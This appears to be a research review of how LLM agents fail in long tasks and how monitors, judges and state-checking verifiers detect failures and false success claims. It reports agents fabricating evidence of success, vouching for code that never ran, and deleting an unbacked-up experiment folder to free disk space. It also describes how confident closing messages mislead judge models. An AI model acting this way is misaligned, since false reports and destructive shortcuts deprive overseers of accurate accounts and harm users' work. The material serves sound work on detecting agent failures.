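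In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was building the site in the wrong folder, and it wrote pages for another 16 steps without an error. At step 23, Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

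The median steps for the decisive error and the point of no return are five steps apart in the table, but the median gap within a single run was only one step. The gap was more than ten steps in 239 runs and zero in 39% of runs. A person might still have saved many of the runs after the point of no return, because Zhao and colleagues define that point by what the agent went on to do.

Visible signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before the point of no return. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after the point of no return. A claim of success late in a troubled run therefore deserves extra suspicion.

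The study used models from 2025. It left out runs that ended abnormally, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems, so it provides no evidence about runs cut short by a preemption or crash.

### Errors that the environment catches

Tests and crash messages can expose mistakes that an agent overlooks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs and had people mark the first mistake in each. In software repair, the agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

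Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from tests, which reveal errors when they fail and confirm fixes when they pass. They call the contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples than their main results. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, and some of the mistakes in repair runs may have been minor. If the explanation is right, a fault in the test command is especially harmful to a coding agent, because a stale "all tests passed" removes the check that otherwise makes up for the agent's poor self-monitoring.

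In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a monitor that checks only that step would miss most of these failures.

A run can pass its tests even though the agent caused damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unnecessary and unsafe actions like this one, and a keyword search missed 77% of them.

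### Whether a model can spot a failed run

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but when given just the task's name, it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point. When also given the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. With or without the requirements, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

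Models also often fail to find where a finished run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete run records and asked them to identify the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed repair runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best results rose to about half.

The models did better when they only had to decide whether a run had failed, but mostly because many of the runs had failed. Precision (P) is the share of runs flagged by a detector that had failed, and recall (R) is the share of failed runs that it flags. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

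| Runs | Share that failed | F1 from flagging every run | Best F1 of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (600) | 51% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Terminal tasks (721) | 75% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

On software repair, five of the six models scored lower than a program that labels every run a failure. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, caught 82% of the failures, but about 39% of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures, and a third of its alarms were false.

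### Naming an injected fault

When a disruption makes a run go wrong, an operator also wants to know what broke. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether telemetry, the log of each step's timing, status, input and output, can show this. They used five applications made of cooperating agents, such as one that writes database queries and one that drafts a book. They ran each application on five inputs, and ran each input once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, for a total of 275 runs.

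The separate fault log described earlier, which listed each fault's type and the affected component, served as the answer key. The researchers gave five models the telemetry condensed to one line per step and asked for a ranked list of possible faults.

DeepSeek-V4 Pro did best, ranking the right fault first in 24.8% of faulted runs, compared with 9% for random guessing. It identified the affected component in 31% of runs where the answer key named one, and both the fault and the component in 22%. Except in the last row, the next table shows how often the right answer was among its top three.

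| Injected fault | Found, of 25 runs |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 24 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 23 |
| A tool took 15 seconds longer | 11 |
| A tool's output was altered | 4 |
| An agent repeated the same call | 2 |
| A safety check passed a request it should have blocked | 1 |
| No fault (correctly recognized) | 22 |

Three random guesses from the 11 options would include the right one in about seven of 25 runs. The model was therefore nearly perfect on explicit errors but worse than chance on altered output, the same pattern agents show when tools fail.

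The results for repeated calls are surprising because the condensed telemetry included a count of identical calls. The researchers' audit program found at least three identical calls in every run with this fault, so a simple counting rule would have caught all of these runs, though it might also have flagged harmless polling. Zhang, Li and colleagues left such rules to future work.

They also gave three of the smaller models a clean run of the same input for comparison. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of cases it found by 55 percentage points for oversized outputs and 35 for slow tools. It did not help with the safety check, and it made the models slightly worse at spotting altered output. Developers rarely have a clean run of the same task to compare with.

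### Judges and confident closing messages

An operator also needs to know whether the agent's report is true. Advani tested whether language models can pick out false successes among the customer-service runs described earlier. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

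Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the runs under five different prompts. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

Advani attributes the poor results to confident closing messages. The judges rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as more likely to be complete, regardless of the actual outcome. They also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that hid it. But the closing message is only part of the explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed it.

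A much simpler program did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counts words and word pairs in a run and learns from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On AppWorld, a similar program that used only the sequence of calls scored 0.95, while no language model exceeded 0.54.

The AppWorld test that produced the 0.95 contained no successful runs, so the program only had to separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. An operator can tell them apart by reading the agent's status entry. The 0.83 is more relevant, but it depends on labeled runs from the same kind of work. When Advani trained the program on airline requests and tested it on retail requests, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to around 0.8, but producing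 those labels requires an oracle, at least for a while.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues got far better results on their sample of coding agents' reports with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each one with the record of the work. FaithDetector's instructions draw on their four categories of false claim.

FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognizing faithful ones. GPT-6 Astra, given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, scored 80.42%.

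For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had 87% recall and 91% precision, catching about 417 of 480 such claims and raising about 42 false alarms. One agent's report described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this, and the plain prompt did not. Another report stated that an installation command had created a file. FaithDetector flagged this claim because the agent had never looked at the file, although the command normally creates it.

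### Why the two results differ

A score of 0.64 for Advani's judges and one of 93% for FaithDetector seem hard to reconcile, but the tests had little in common:

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | GPT-6 Astra |
| Input | A customer-service run | A coding report and the record of the work before it |
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Does the record support this claim? |
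| Source of the labels | The final state of a database | People who read the same record |
| Measure | AUROC | Macro-F1 |

The source of the labels probably matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues left out claims that the record could not settle, so the detector's input always contained the answer. Advani's judges had to infer the state of a database they could not query.

FaithDetector therefore detects overclaims. It would probably accept a report that repeats a stale "all tests passed". Its 93% score does not measure how many false successes it would catch.

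The newer model helps too, since even a plain prompt to GPT-6 Astra scored about 80%. But the fairly recent judges that Rahman and colleagues used, including GPT-5.5, also struggled to determine whether a whole run had failed. This suggests the narrower question explains part of the gap. A fair test would run GPT-6 Astra on Advani's data, once with each question, and grade both sets of answers against the database.

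### What evidence a check needs

A check on a run needs the task's requirements, the state of the target system before and after the run, and a way to tell which version of the work each piece of evidence applies to. The agent's account can help locate evidence, but the result should not be based on it.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a verifier for agents that operate phones and desktop computers, not coding agents. After the run ends, the verifier breaks the task into requirements and checks each one by reading screens, files and databases. The agent's completion message cannot by itself satisfy a requirement. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier gives no verdict.

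Compared with a model that judged each run in a single pass, VeriCUA roughly halved the share of failed runs accepted as successes, from 15.4% to 7.7% on Android tasks and from 27.9% to 13.9% on desktop tasks. It reached a decision on about 80% of the runs. Part of the improvement comes from counting the undecided runs as failures.

*Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, and shows how a conversation record can mislead a verifier. One task required an agent to verify a customer's identity, which adds an entry to a database. A verifier written by a standard coding agent accepted either that entry or a conversation in which the customer supplied personal details. The *Veritas* verifier accepted only the entry, found none, and correctly failed the run. In *Veritas*, nothing in the conversation can overturn the result of comparing the state before and after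 the run, if that comparison can settle the requirement.

A state check can also wrongly reject good work if it lacks a correct expected state. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write such checks, one agent's check had no usable expected state and rejected a correct run. Another agent first performed the task in the real environment and recorded the result. Its check accepted all nine correct runs and rejected all eight incorrect ones.

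### Checks that need no judgment

Many of the most useful checks on a coding agent are ordinary programs. For the crash on empty input, a script could do the following without a language model:

- Rerun the tests on the exact commit in the pull request, in a fresh sandbox.
- Query the code host for the pull request's latest commit, and count the open pull requests for the fix.
- Compare the time of the last edit with the time of the last test run.
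- List the tool calls that returned an error, timed out or never returned a result.

Comparing edit and test times would catch a common kind of overclaim, in which a coding agent vouches for code whose final version never ran. Wang, Qian and colleagues found this in four of the six contradicted reports on agents built from scratch.

Rerunning the tests shows only what the tests cover, and querying the code host requires a working connection. But the agent's confident closing message cannot influence any result these checks return.

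### The cost of false alarms

A detector's precision falls as the problem becomes rarer, even if the detector itself doesn't change. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. If that rate and its recall stayed the same, 1,000 claims would produce these results:

| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (about the share in the test) | 174 | 18 | 91% |
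| 5% | 43 | 21 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 22 | 28% |

As agents' reports become more accurate, the same detector will therefore waste more of its users' time per error found.

Differences in the share of false successes also distort one of Advani's comparisons. When each detector flagged 10% of runs, the word-counting program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of false successes. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison. Half of the program's alarms at this setting were false, and Advani recommends the program only for choosing which runs a person should review.

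False alarms do more harm when a detector interrupts the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the steps of a run, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut the success rate of MiniMax M2.1 by about 26 percentage points and left that of GLM-4.7 almost unchanged.

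Whether interruption helps depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without interruption, *r* the share of those failures that interruption rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so interruption would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and interruption raised its success rate slightly. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed 30% of its tasks would lose about 36 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because agents often handle corrections badly.

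None of these tasks involved coding, but the formula applies to any agent. It also helps explain why the monitor in ImpasseBench did well when a barrier blocked the agent, since those runs nearly always failed without help.

Judging a run only after it ends avoids disrupting good work partway through. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, with about five attempts per task, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, with about three. Running several attempts multiplies the cost of each task, and it is safe only if the attempts stay inside their sandboxes. If each attempt opened its own pull request, for example, someone would have to close all but the chosen one.
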